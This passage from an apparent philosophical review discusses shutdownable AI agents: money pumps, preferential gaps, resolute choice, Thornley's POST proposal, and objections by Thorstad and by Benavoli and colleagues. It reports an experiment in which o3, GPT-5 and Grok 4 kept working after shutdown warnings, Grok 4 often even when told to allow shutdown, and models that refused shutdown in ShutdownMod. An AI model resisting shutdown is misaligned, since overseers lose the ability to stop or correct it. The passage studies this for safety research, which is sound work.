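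This policy had a complete preference ordering, so a money pump is not evidence that a policy lacks one. If training removed the bonus, the policy would follow its ordering more reliably and fit the theorems better.

Agents with preferential gaps are vulnerable to a different money pump. Suppose an agent prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but can't rank pistachio against either. It might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with ice cream it likes less than what it started with.

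Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this through resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. It could plan never to end up with plain mint, and so refuse the second swap after making the first. Some philosophers consider this irrational, because the agent's preference between pistachio and mint then depends on what it owned earlier. Thornley answers that an engineer only needs to know that an agent can behave this way. This is a good reply to the claim that avoiding sure losses requires a complete ordering.

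However, the agent needs to remember its earlier trades, which a language model cannot do if each offer comes in a new conversation. The agent's refusal will also look like a context effect to anyone who sees only the second offer.

Resolute choice would also protect the agent that responds to polite wording from some money pumps, but that agent would still resist blunt requests to shut down. Avoiding exploitation and allowing shutdown are separate goals, and training for one can undermine the other. For example, a consistency reward could remove preferential gaps between early and late shutdowns, so developers who want those gaps should leave pairs of early and late shutdowns out of that training.

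### Requests and human wishes

Thorstad objects that the First Theorem leaves out conditional preferences. A dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it than drop it, but would rather drop it if its owner tells it to. The theorem describes an agent that chooses between staying on and shutting down when nobody has asked it to do either.

Thorstad adds a stage in which a person may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request can affect the agent's preferences in two ways. The request is evidence that continuing could turn out badly, so an agent that wants good results may prefer to stop. It also becomes part of the history, so an agent that respects people's wishes can be indifferent to interfering with the button when nobody has made a request, but object to interfering after one. That agent would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

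An agent that stops when its operator asks, and otherwise keeps working, can have one stable ordering of histories, because the request changes the facts. It would show a framing effect, and its ordering would be unstable, if two requests with the same sender, reason and meaning produced different choices.

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept solving mathematics problems between 88% and 95% of the time after a warning that they were about to shut down. When the prompt also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The first two results fit Thorstad's account well. Grok 4's result, and the refusals after a confirmed signature in *ShutdownMod*, show that models can't be relied on to respect a clear request. But Thorstad is mainly concerned with catastrophes, and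 neither experiment gave the models reason to think that continuing would cause one.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, also argue that preferences about shutdown should depend on the human's instruction. They derive a version of Thornley's result by assuming that preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so that the two values add up. Their solution is to give the instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh it.

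In the paperclip example, a large bonus for obedience is not equivalent to lexical priority. With a bonus of 1, the agent resists once N is above 2.5, and with a bonus of 100 it resists once N is above about 126. Under lexical priority, no value of N makes it resist. The ordering can also be complete, so this solution doesn't need gaps between early and late shutdowns. But the agent has to recognise every form of disobedience, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

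Thorstad also argues that POST makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent collects coins on a grid for two steps, and can press a button to gain three more steps. An ordinary agent presses it to collect more coins, while an agent with POST is equally likely to choose either length, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thorstad compares this to refusing to pay taxes because you would be richer without paying, whether or not you go to jail. That reasoning ignores that paying keeps you out of jail.

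Thornley anticipates this objection with the case of a driver who pays $10 to protect a car from vandals. Paying makes sense because the driver prefers an intact windscreen, whereas an agent with POST has no corresponding preference for a longer life. This defends the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's objection is that the owner loses out, because an agent that won't use resources to prevent a deliberate shutdown also won't use them to prevent an accidental one, even when its owner would want it to.
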